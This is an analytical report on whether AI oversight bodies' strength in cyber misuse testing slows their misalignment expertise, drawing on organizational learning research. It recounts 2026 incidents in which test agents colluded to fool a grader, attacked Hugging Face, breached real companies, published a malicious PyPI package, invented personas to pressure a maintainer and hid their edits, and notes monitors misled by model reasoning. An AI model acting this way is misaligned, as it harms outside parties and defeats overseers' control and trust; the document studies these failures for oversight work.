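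In October the US centre published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed action that compromises the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it. For example, if an agent copied private files to an outside server because it followed an instruction hidden in a web page, that wouldn't be a control incident. If it copied them to finish its task sooner, it could be. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to check the agent's records for hidden instructions, which requires knowledge of both misuse and misalignment.

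The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies' document recommends having independent auditors assess how well an organization controls and monitors its agents and detects incidents. Much of this is familiar security work. Someone who tests computer networks can check whether an agent can reach the internet or whether the shutdown procedure works. The US centre may therefore be well placed to advise on containing a misaligned agent, even though its mandate doesn't require it to measure how often American models are misaligned.

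Companies' own decisions now depend on harder judgements. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also says it uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and measures how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

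An outside auditor of such a company would have to answer several questions, and they need different skills.

| Question | Closest existing skill |
|---|---|
| Can the model get out of its test environment? | Computer security |
| Would a monitor notice if it misbehaved? | Attacking monitors and reading logs |
| Did anyone instruct it to do what it did? | Investigating security incidents |
| Does it behave as intended when nobody prompts it? | Propensity evaluation and interpretability |
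| Does the evidence support the safety case? | Statistics and knowledge of how the model was trained |

A security firm could make a good start on the first three questions in the table. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that people commonly group the catastrophic risks of advanced AI into weapons, cyber attacks and autonomous behaviour. An audit team with experts only in weapons and cyber attacks might write a competent report that leaves the last two questions unanswered.

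At OpenAI, an internal safety group may review the company's decisions about a model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. To judge the same decisions properly, an outside auditor would need records of how the company trained the model.

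## Is skill in misuse testing holding back expertise in misalignment?

Skill in misuse testing could hold back expertise in misalignment if it ties up the people and money that an oversight body needs to learn the other kind of work. Written out, the argument is:

1. AI oversight bodies are better at testing for misuse than at looking for misalignment.
2. Misuse tests give results sooner, and those results win more money, access to models and recognition.
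3. Both kinds of work draw on the same people and funds.
4. Expertise in misalignment therefore grows too slowly.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, so it is best treated as an inference from the theory of the competency trap. Parts of it are familiar. Researchers have noted that most evaluations measure abilities, and the UK's AI Security Institute has admitted keeping one practice in its cyber testing for too long, but neither blamed the neglect of misalignment on skill at something else. The three premises also don't establish the conclusion, because misuse testing might take staff and money from misalignment work and still teach an organization enough to make up for the loss.

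### Do the premises hold?

The gap in skill is real, at least in the UK. The institute's newest simulated network, Zero Energy, models a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it has no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. A model starts with a connection but no login details, and has to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research computers.

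Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

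The institute also specified what the result left open. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, the testers had turned off one of Windows's protections, and a badly configured router let the models start closer to their target than intended. Experienced testers can write such a list because they know roughly how each item affects an attacker. But the institute still doesn't know how much a model's ability to recognize a test changes the results of the sabotage tests.

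Misuse tests don't always take less time overall than misalignment tests. The institute published a simulation of unsanctioned attacks two months after an incident in July 2026, less than half the time it took to build Zero Energy. But misuse testers get confirmation sooner. A model either recovers the password or it doesn't, whereas the institute took 87 days to publish a study of why a model had misbehaved in July.

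Cyber test results reach powerful people. The Turkish news site TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that the prime minister received the Zero Energy findings before he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. A year earlier, the four headline findings in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* all concerned what models could do and how fast they were improving. A clean result is hard to publicize, especially when nobody knows how much it proves. Computer Weekly reported that the AI Security Institute's research had also found no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the models it tested, but the government did not include this in its headline findings.

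The evidence on access to models is more mixed. Developers switch off their cyber filters for the institute because they trust it as a tester, which helps its work on both misuse and misalignment. Developers have also given outside investigators some unusual access after incidents of apparent misalignment. OpenAI let three researchers work on its premises for a total of six days and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Anthropic has signed an extendable eight-week agreement that allows METR to examine transcripts and speak to Anthropic employees.

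There are no public figures on how the AI Security Institute divides its budget or its testers' time, so the evidence that misuse and misalignment work share resources is indirect. The institute's Red Team publishes work on both jailbreaks and sabotage, and some of the same people probably do both. But the institute also publishes under separate headings for control and for model transparency. A manager can't easily turn a specialist in network attacks into an interpretability researcher, so misuse and misalignment work probably compete more for money than for individual recruits.

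Success in misuse testing can even help fund work on misalignment. Suppose an oversight body spends 30 per cent of a £100 million budget on misalignment. If its cyber results persuade ministers to raise the budget to £150 million, and the share for misalignment falls to 25 per cent, spending on misalignment still rises from £30 million to £37.5 million. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly the models are changing.

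### Attacks during cyber tests

In July 2026, three organizations disclosed or discovered that AI agents had attacked real targets during tests of their hacking ability. These incidents help check whether misuse testers see every problem as a security problem, because an unauthorized break-in can look like a containment failure or like misalignment.

The largest attack hit Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to capture a secret string, called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

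OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But it had given some of them impossible tasks by mistake, and while looking for ways to cheat, these agents noticed others through a shared software repository called Artifactory. One set up a message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

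Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method, so they began several large projects to fool it. Some agents took risks that could make them fail their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked.

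Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, which is more worrying. A company can restrict access to its answers, but an agent that tries to deceive its grader could do so in any graded task.

Warning signs had appeared earlier. According to OpenAI's own technical report, agents had used Artifactory to communicate with one another in May and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, people had seen a milder version of the problem before the serious one.

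On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. Each test required a model to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's computer. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the people who set up the tests had mistakenly left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a name similar to its target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In its reasoning, the model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

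Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped after identifying the accounts as real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

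The UK institute discovered its own incident on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute shut down the tests within about an hour of discovering the attack.

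The institute then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, which involved seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

### Containment or misalignment?

Outside experts disagreed about what had gone wrong. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, told Scientific American that the common failure in the incidents was a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks in the UK test "entirely unsurprising", since the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off their filters.

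Others focused on what the agents were trying to do. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, called the UK case "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted by means that nobody wanted. His reading is a reason not to assume that a background in security keeps people from noticing misalignment.

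In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. But by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had behaved recklessly. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clues that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

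This could be the law of the instrument at work, where an organization first fits a new problem into a familiar category. Anthropic explained it more simply, saying it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Either way, the first interpretation lasted only about six weeks.

The organizations' responses also included both kinds of remedy.

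| | Isolation, access and monitoring | Training and tests for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards against unauthorized action by the model itself; broader monitoring for misaligned behaviour | Changes to training data and to grading during reinforcement learning; new alignment tests |
| Anthropic | Better isolated test environments; monitors that block actions as they happen; stricter rules for outside testing partners | New tests, including a task with no permitted solution; repair or removal of training tasks that encourage misbehaviour; more alignment training |
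| UK institute | Tighter control of internet access; live monitoring; checks that a task is solvable as intended | A simulation of similar attacks; a study of Mythos 5's reasoning; a review of past tests for similar conduct |

If these organizations could see only a security problem, the right-hand column would be nearly empty. The UK institute did put security fixes first. Its initial report set out changes to its networks, monitoring and test design, and promised an analysis of alignment, which the institute published on 23 October. That order makes sense when agents have just attacked strangers on the internet, because a tester can close a connection immediately but may need months to find out why a model misused it.

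OpenAI's changes are harder to interpret because some were probably under way before July. In its account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it has to guard against both malicious users and unauthorized action by the model. Astra's system card reports a trial on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that evaluation awareness limits what such results can show.

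Some security measures also depend on understanding misalignment. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Monitors that blocked actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A team that knew only about network security might have installed the first kind of monitor and thought it was enough.

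OpenAI and Anthropic are developers with their own alignment researchers, so their behaviour provides little direct evidence about oversight bodies. The UK institute is the better test of the hypothesis, but it is a single, unusually well-funded organization.

### Misalignment found by misuse testers

The best evidence against the hypothesis is that misuse tests found the misalignment. The institute's sabotage tests had found no confirmed sabotage when models started from scratch. A routine comparison of two simulated networks then revealed invented identities and deception of a real person, though nobody had designed it to look for either.

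The conditions were permissive, and some instructions were faulty. In several runs, the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. OpenAI points out that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. The institute agrees that these choices contributed, but notes that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

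The institute's follow-up addressed part of this objection. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, the institute put it in a simulation that included software projects outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra, without being asked, completed an attack on that software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. When the testers rewrote the instructions to permit only listed, local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

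Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The older models never asked. A tester who recorded only completed attacks would have missed this difference, which could matter to a company deciding how to supervise the model.

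The main weakness is that Astra may have realized it was in a simulation. The institute thinks the model might try the same thing outside one, but cannot say how likely that is.

For its October study, the institute gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to a certain point in the July attack, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the testers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out, or wrongly concluded that the person was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one, which suggests bias more than confusion.

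Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic separately replayed the same incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. A faulty prompt does not adequately explain the attack, since the other models faced similar conditions and mostly did not attack.

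So within three months, an organization known for its cyber testing had detected an unfamiliar kind of misconduct, built a simulation to look for it in a new model, and studied the reasoning behind it. It could hardly have done this without people who understood software attacks.

### Absorptive capacity

One of the people who developed the idea of the competency trap also helped develop the theory behind this objection. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that an organization can use outside knowledge only if it already knows something related. They defined *absorptive capacity* as the ability to recognize the value of new information, take it in and apply it. For example, they cited a study of students learning the programming language LISP. Those who already knew another language, Pascal, learned LISP more effectively, partly because they understood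 the general ideas behind programming.

Cohen and Levinthal therefore thought that a firm's research both produces discoveries and enables the firm to understand other people's. A firm that does no chemistry may not notice when a university publishes a reaction it could use, and may not know whom to ask about it. Cohen and Levinthal's data on US manufacturers broadly fitted the idea that firms spend money on research partly to keep this ability.

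Applied to AI oversight, the theory suggests that misuse testers learn about misalignment faster because of what they already know. In the July detection, for example, a network security specialist recognized suspicious traffic, the evaluation team knew how to read the agent's records, and people familiar with open-source software could see what the agent was trying to do to the maintainer. An oversight body that had worked only on theories of misalignment might have missed the attack or taken longer to stop it.

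However, Cohen and Levinthal also thought that a lack of absorptive capacity could keep an organization out of a field, which they called "lockout". If a firm fails to invest early in a fast-moving technology, it may lack the knowledge to recognize later developments, so it sees no reason to invest then either. Unlike a competency trap, lockout can happen even when the organization's old skills don't work well, because the cause is a lack of knowledge about the new field.

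The benefit therefore depends on how closely related the two fields are. Misuse testing should help most with misalignment that involves hacking, fraud or escape from a test environment. It should help less with a model that gives slightly biased advice on safety research, because such advice creates no suspicious traffic. The risk of a competency trap may thus differ for each kind of misalignment.

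Misuse tests also produce evidence that people don't necessarily read. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the relevant ones. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The UK institute is reviewing its past tests for conduct that nobody noticed at the time.

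A week before its July incident, the institute had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. So it knew that agents would break the rules of a test, but it still ran one with open internet access and no purpose-built monitoring. In fairness, a week is a short time to redesign an evaluation, and cheating in a simulation is much less serious than deceiving a stranger. But the institute described a more general problem, which was that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

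That is a small, well-documented case of an organization keeping a practised routine after conditions had changed. Open access had worked well because it let testers measure what an attacker could do with a model. The case is still only weak evidence of a competency trap, because the institute's security staff already knew how to carry out the better routine, which was to restrict the connection and watch the agents. The institute says it used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

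### Four other explanations

Expertise in misalignment might grow slowly for reasons that have nothing to do with skill in misuse testing.

Governments may have asked their agencies to focus on something other than misalignment. This explains much of what the US centre does, but less of what the UK institute does, since it kept expanding its alignment work after its name changed. A mandate can also hide a competency trap, because officials may write it around what an agency already does well. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether the agency asked for a wider mandate or resisted one.

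Limited access to models may also be holding back expertise in misalignment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that access, an oversight body can practise describing misbehaviour but gets little practice in finding its cause.

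Access alone may not be enough, though. Anthropic has access to all of its own models, training data and records, but when it studied them to find the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it could not identify a single root cause. It did find that more alignment training reduced the bias on a separate test, which an outside body would have struggled to discover.

That result fits a third explanation, that nobody has good enough methods yet. The events of 2026 support AISI's earlier view that tests for misalignment are immature. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution. Its new tests cover that situation, but tests based on a past incident may not reveal the next one. AISI calls the search for entirely new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question.

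Immature methods seem to explain more of the gap than any other single cause. Developers have more money and better access than any oversight body, and they employ specialists who work only on alignment, yet they also miss serious problems. If skill in misuse testing were the main obstacle, those specialists should be doing much better than the oversight bodies. But the two explanations can reinforce each other, because methods often improve with practice. An organization that waits for a mature method before starting may be making the same mistake as the office that rejected routine B.

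Finally, misuse may be the greater danger, in which case concentrating on it is not a competency trap. The Zero Energy results came during an outage at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, after what Engadget describes as an AI-powered hack. The NCSC advised organizations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. When attacks can cut people off from their benefits, a government has good reason to want to know how capable the attackers' tools are.

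This defence was stronger before 2026. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, Help Net Security reports. Misalignment is now a present harm as well as a possible future one, so an oversight body that ranks risks by current harm would have to move some effort towards it.

### Telling the explanations apart

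Each explanation predicts something different about what would happen if conditions changed.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competency trap | With equal powers, money and access, the bodies most practised in misuse testing are slowest to adopt useful tests for misalignment, and drop them after poor early results | Practised bodies adopt them as quickly as new ones |
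| Political mandate | Work on misalignment grows soon after ministers ask for it, however practised the body is at misuse testing | A body with a clear instruction to study misalignment still neglects it |
| Limited access | The same testers find much more once they can run the models freely and study their training | Testers with full access miss the same problems |
| Immature methods | Well-funded specialists also fail, and a new method improves results in many organizations at once | Specialists reliably find problems that oversight bodies miss with the same access |
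| Defensible priority | Officials compare likely harms in writing, and spending changes when the estimates do | Spending stays the same after the estimates change |

The evidence so far least supports a strong version of the competency trap. The UK institute adopted new tests within months of an incident and had improved its sabotage tests before that. No AI oversight body is known to have tried a promising method for detecting misalignment and then abandoned it because cyber tests gave better results. Such a case might not be public, since organizations seldom announce the pilot projects they drop.

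A weaker version is still plausible. The institute might keep adding tests for misalignment but put its best people and most of its computing power into cyber work, because staff are more confident of getting results there. Its output would then grow in both areas while the difference in skill remained. To detect this, a researcher would need data on staff time and computing costs, and a record of the proposals managers had turned down.

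An experiment could measure how much the skills overlap. Researchers could recruit experienced misuse testers and equally able programmers without that experience, give both groups the same training in alignment audits, and ask them to investigate models with planted faults. They would also need to include models without planted faults, as the sandbagging exercise did.

If the misuse testers learned faster, that would support the argument from absorptive capacity. If they learned more slowly, or kept looking for an outside attacker when there was none, that would support Kaplan's idea of trained incapacity. Even if they clearly learned faster, that would not rule out a competency trap, because their managers might still find it more rewarding to keep them on cyber work.

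The institute could also usefully study its decision to leave the internet open, including when it first judged the risk acceptable, whether anyone proposed closer monitoring before July, and, if so, why the proposal failed. If managers refused because monitoring would spoil the measurement of cyber ability, that would suggest that success at one task was getting in the way of another. If nobody proposed closer monitoring, the problem was more likely a lack of attention. If managers agreed but had no engineers free to build the monitor, the cause would be a shortage of staff.

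## How can an organization keep exploring, and what does it cost?

An organization can keep exploring if it doesn't abandon new methods just because their early results are poor. This takes money and staff time, and the organization gives up some output from the methods it already uses well. It can also try so many new methods that it masters none of them.

Levinthal and March wrote that proposed remedies usually work through incentives, structure, beliefs or the selection of people. Each acts on a different part of the loop between practice and results.

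### Four levers

Incentives can encourage exploration by increasing the rewards for success or reducing the losses from failure. A patent rewards the few inventors who succeed, and bankruptcy law limits what an unsuccessful founder can lose. Levinthal and March thought organizations were generally better at limiting losses than at offering very large rewards. A public inspectorate can't give its staff a share in a discovery, but it could promise not to count a year spent on a disappointing test against them. The test would still perform poorly at first, but the inspector would have less reason to abandon it.

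An organization's structure can encourage exploration by making the old routine work less well. If departments forget past lessons or communicate badly, they refine current practice less efficiently and end up trying other things. Levinthal and March expected most of these accidental experiments to be foolish and a very few to be valuable, so this is a poor way for a safety inspectorate to explore. An organization can also put new work in a separate unit, but Levinthal and March warned that the most likely result is "a variety of uncoordinated exploitation", because each unit may settle into a routine of its own.

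People tend to be cautious when their results are slightly above their target. They take more risks as they fall further below it, until their survival is in doubt. They also take more risks when they have been very successful. A target based on an organization's own past results discourages exploration because the target stays close to current results. If the organization compares itself with the best performers elsewhere, it will usually fall short and have more reason to try something new.

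People also take more risks when they underestimate them. Levinthal and March noted that false feedback about the value of exploration can break a competency trap, and that an economy may benefit from overconfident firms even if most of them fail. An oversight body can't rely on overconfidence, since too much trust in a new alignment test could lead it to declare a dangerous model safe. It needs people who will practise a new method before they trust it.

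Promotions affect exploration because the people promoted decide which methods get funding. Levinthal and March thought that the overconfidence of people promoted for past success may help to sustain exploration. But if testers win promotion mainly for quick, clear findings, the people in charge will be those most practised in the old routine. An organization could counter this by also promoting people who ran careful trials of methods that failed.

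### Stocks of knowledge

Levinthal and March described how organizations often watch for problems before they arrive and then choose a response from those they already know, especially when there is little time to act. An organization that tries to compress five years of learning into one will usually spend more or learn less.

Organizations therefore keep stocks of knowledge, including contingency plans, information about technologies and politics, and contacts with experts elsewhere. Choosing what to keep is fairly easy if only a few situations can arise and the right responses stay the same. Otherwise, the organization has to guess which skills to build before it needs them.

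The UK institute's incident in July 2026 shows how it helps to have expertise before it is needed. The institute already had people who could recognize suspicious network traffic and stop the tests quickly, but it took nearly three months to publish its study of the model's reasoning. A team with more practice at such studies might have finished sooner.

An oversight body can't know which alignment test it will need in two years, but it can build skills useful for many tests, such as reading training records, studying a model's internal activity and designing realistic scenarios. Such broad knowledge also helps it judge and use other people's discoveries, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts.

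### Separate units under common leadership

Management researchers call an organization *ambidextrous* if it can both explore and exploit well. In *Organizational Ambidexterity*, a guide to this research, Hill (2023) traces the term to Robert Duncan, who in 1976 proposed using one structure to start an innovation and another to carry it out.

Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman proposed in 2004 that organizations should explore and exploit in separate units, under a closely integrated senior team. Separation gives the new unit time to practise before anyone compares it with the old one. The senior team divides resources between the units and can spread a successful method to the rest of the organization. O'Reilly and Tushman argued from several case studies that this design was better than others at producing breakthrough innovations. Polaroid's delay in selling a digital camera shows that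 a new unit also needs senior managers who will use its work.

Cristina Gibson and Julian Birkinshaw offered an alternative the same year, in which people within one unit decide how to divide their time. Managers set demanding goals and enforce discipline, but also provide support and trust. Gibson and Birkinshaw found in survey data that these conditions were linked to ambidexterity and better performance. Hill also describes a study of the NUMMI car plant in California, where employees combined routine and non-routine work, helped by extensive training and a high level of trust.

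### Does ambidexterity pay?

The average benefit of ambidexterity may be small. *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity* (Kerry and DeSimone, 2019) reports that a 2013 meta-analysis of 25 studies, *Organizational ambidexterity and performance* by Paulina Junni and colleagues, found an overall correlation of only 0.06 between ambidexterity and performance. A correlation of that size would account for less than half of one per cent of the variation in performance.

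Kerry and DeSimone's own estimate, from 24 samples, was about 0.24 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.36), which would account for roughly 6 per cent of the variation. But results differed greatly between samples, and chance explained only about 3 per cent of those differences, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular organization should expect. Another meta-analysis, *Exploration, Exploitation, Ambidexterity, and Firm Performance* (2014), covered 117 studies and more than 21,000 firms and reported strong effects on performance.

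The methods may exaggerate the benefit. Junni and colleagues found stronger effects in studies that relied on people's perceptions of performance and in studies with data from a single point in time. A manager who is proud of a company may rate both its innovation and its results highly. Researchers who measure both at once also can't tell whether exploration made the company successful or success paid for the exploration.

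In 51 of the 53 samples that Kerry and DeSimone examined, firms that explored more also tended to exploit more. This is evidence against the idea that a firm must always choose between the two, but exploration still takes resources. A rich firm can afford more of both, while a body with a fixed number of testers has to decide how to divide their time.

Newer syntheses differ on whether to separate exploration from exploitation. *Structural and Contextual Approaches to Ambidexterity* (Fourne, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019) combined 114 studies of 33,492 organizations and found that separate units helped firms of all sizes to balance the two, particularly in high-technology settings, but that service firms did better without them. An AI oversight body provides a service and works with advanced technology, so these findings give it reasons both for and against separate units.

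*Managing the tensions between exploration and exploitation*, another meta-analysis, found that firms gained most when they balanced the two activities at the same time throughout the organization. They may gain less by balancing them in different places or at different times. In a more recent article, Chehab and Liu still consider it unclear whether firms perform better when they balance the two within units or across them.

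Results are more consistent for age, and both *Managing the tensions* and Kerry and DeSimone's analysis found larger benefits in older organizations. The UK institute dates only from November 2023, so it may have less to gain than these averages suggest.

Studies agree less about the long run, which matters most for a competency trap. Kerry and DeSimone found that exploration and exploitation together explained about 12 per cent of the variation in performance when studies measured performance over more than a year, compared with 2.5 per cent over shorter periods. That comparison used only 12 samples, and *Managing the tensions* suggests that balancing the two may not bring its strongest benefits in the long term.

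### Partly isolated groups

A simulation gives a clearer reason to separate groups, but also a reason not to separate them completely. *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006) adapts March's model by removing the code, so members learn directly from one another. The model has 100 facts, and members work in groups of seven. The organization has 1,000 members according to the paper's appendix, but 280 according to its main text.

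Each member starts with six contacts, nearly all in the same group. The researchers then replace some of these contacts with people chosen at random from other groups. Members can see which of their contacts are doing better than they are, but not which beliefs are responsible. On each fact, a member has a 30 per cent chance of adopting the majority view among those better performers.

The facts come in blocks of five, and a member scores for a block only if all five beliefs are right, so four right beliefs score the same as none. This makes the problem harder than March's, because a member can be close to a good solution without any sign of it.

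Fang and colleagues ran each setting 100 times. The organization formed the most accurate beliefs when about 10 per cent of links crossed between groups. More links between groups made learning faster but the final result worse, because everyone adopted the same beliefs before the groups had developed different ones. When every member was linked to every other, the average score was about 37 out of 100.

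Complete isolation was even worse, with an average score close to zero. A member has a one in three chance of starting with the right belief about any fact, so the chance of starting with a whole block of five facts right is (1/3)^5, or one in 243. The chance that anyone starts with a particular block right is less than 3 per cent in a group of seven, but about 98 per cent among 1,000 people. Nearly every good solution therefore exists somewhere in the organization, but an isolated group cannot learn about solutions found outside it.

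The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), reports that a moderate number of links also works best when the researchers vary staff turnover, the complexity of the problem and how fast the world changes. In the model, however, members can always tell who is doing better. Two teams looking for misalignment may hold different views for years without learning which is right, and more meetings won't settle it. They need tests with known answers, such as AI models with planted faults.

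### The failure trap

An organization determined to avoid a competency trap can fall into the failure trap, where it keeps adopting new methods and dropping them before it has had enough practice to make them work. Bad ideas and overoptimistic targets help keep this cycle going.

The invented inspection office shows how much damage lack of practice alone can do. Suppose every new routine has a potential of 100, the same as routine B. The office will use a routine 21 times and can follow one of three policies.

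| Policy | Faults found in 21 uses |
|---|---|
| Keep the old routine | 1,238 |
| Adopt one new routine and stay with it | 1,753 |
| Try seven new routines for three uses each | 904 |

The office that keeps changing routines finds the fewest faults, even though every routine it tries is better than the old one. It goes through the initial setback of a new routine seven times and never reaches the fourth use, when the benefits begin.

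Levinthal and March thought an exceptionally good new idea or a fairly rapid fall in aspirations could break the cycle of a failure trap. A competency trap calls for a rapid rise in aspirations instead. A director who demands better results can therefore help an organization in a competency trap, but may prolong a failure trap. Before changing the target, the director needs to know whether staff have been repeating one method for too long or abandoning each new one too soon.

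An oversight body could fall into a failure trap by replacing its alignment tests too often. It might build a test, find that models recognize it, and move to a different design before anyone has learned to make the first one realistic. The UK institute has so far avoided this by improving its sabotage tests over several rounds instead of replacing them.

The body still has to retire some tests, because a model may have seen a published scenario in training, or a scenario may measure the wrong thing. When the body retires a test, it can keep the team, the software and the records of what went wrong, and use them for the next one.

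### A separate misalignment team

No published study appears to have tested these remedies in an AI oversight body. Applying them there means extrapolating from firms, simulations and the experience of other regulators. Wilden and colleagues caution against generalizing about exploration and exploitation across settings.

A misalignment team with its own budget would not have to compete with cyber testers for funding each time it got a poor result. It would also need its own measures of success. A cyber team can count completed attacks, but a misalignment team judged that way would look idle. It could instead report how many planted faults it finds, how often it wrongly flags a sound model, and which weaknesses it has removed from its tests. A new team can improve on these measures before its methods are good enough to certify anything.

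If a body with 100 misuse testers moved 15 of them to the new team, it would lose 15 per cent of its hours for misuse testing. It might lose little skill, because experienced staff improve slowly. In the invented office, one more use of the old routine raises its yield by less than one fault. But misuse testers have to keep developing new tests, because even the hardest ones soon become too easy for new models. With fewer people, the body might finish the next test after the model it was meant to measure had already arrived.

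Separation could also keep the misalignment team from seeing relevant evidence. Cyber testers found the most striking misalignment of 2026, so the misalignment team should have access to their logs, and a few people should work in both teams. Fang and colleagues' result supports having some links between teams, but the 10 per cent figure is not a staffing rule.

The evidence for a separate team is moderate. It comes from many firms, but the findings on service firms are a reason for caution. The warning about uncoordinated exploitation is another, because the new team could become very good at one sabotage test and stop looking for anything else.

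### A trial with a fixed length

Managers could agree in advance how long to try a new alignment test, who will work on it and what would count as progress. This stops a few bad results from ending the trial before the team has had the practice that might improve its results. It also removes the bias in Denrell's example, which arises because people take fewer samples after a disappointing start.

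This option depends less on evidence from firms than the others do, because its benefit follows from the mathematics. But an average over the whole trial will still understate the eventual performance of a method that improves with practice, so managers should give more weight to the later results.

Longer trials add more faults when the new method is bad. Suppose the invented office will use a routine twenty more times and tries one with a potential of only 50. A three-use trial adds about 115 faults, and a seven-use trial adds about 207. The longer trial is worthwhile only if there is more than about a 30 per cent chance that the routine is good, with a potential of 100, compared with 20 per cent for the shorter trial. But the lower threshold applies only if three uses are enough to recognize a good routine, and in the earlier example they weren't.

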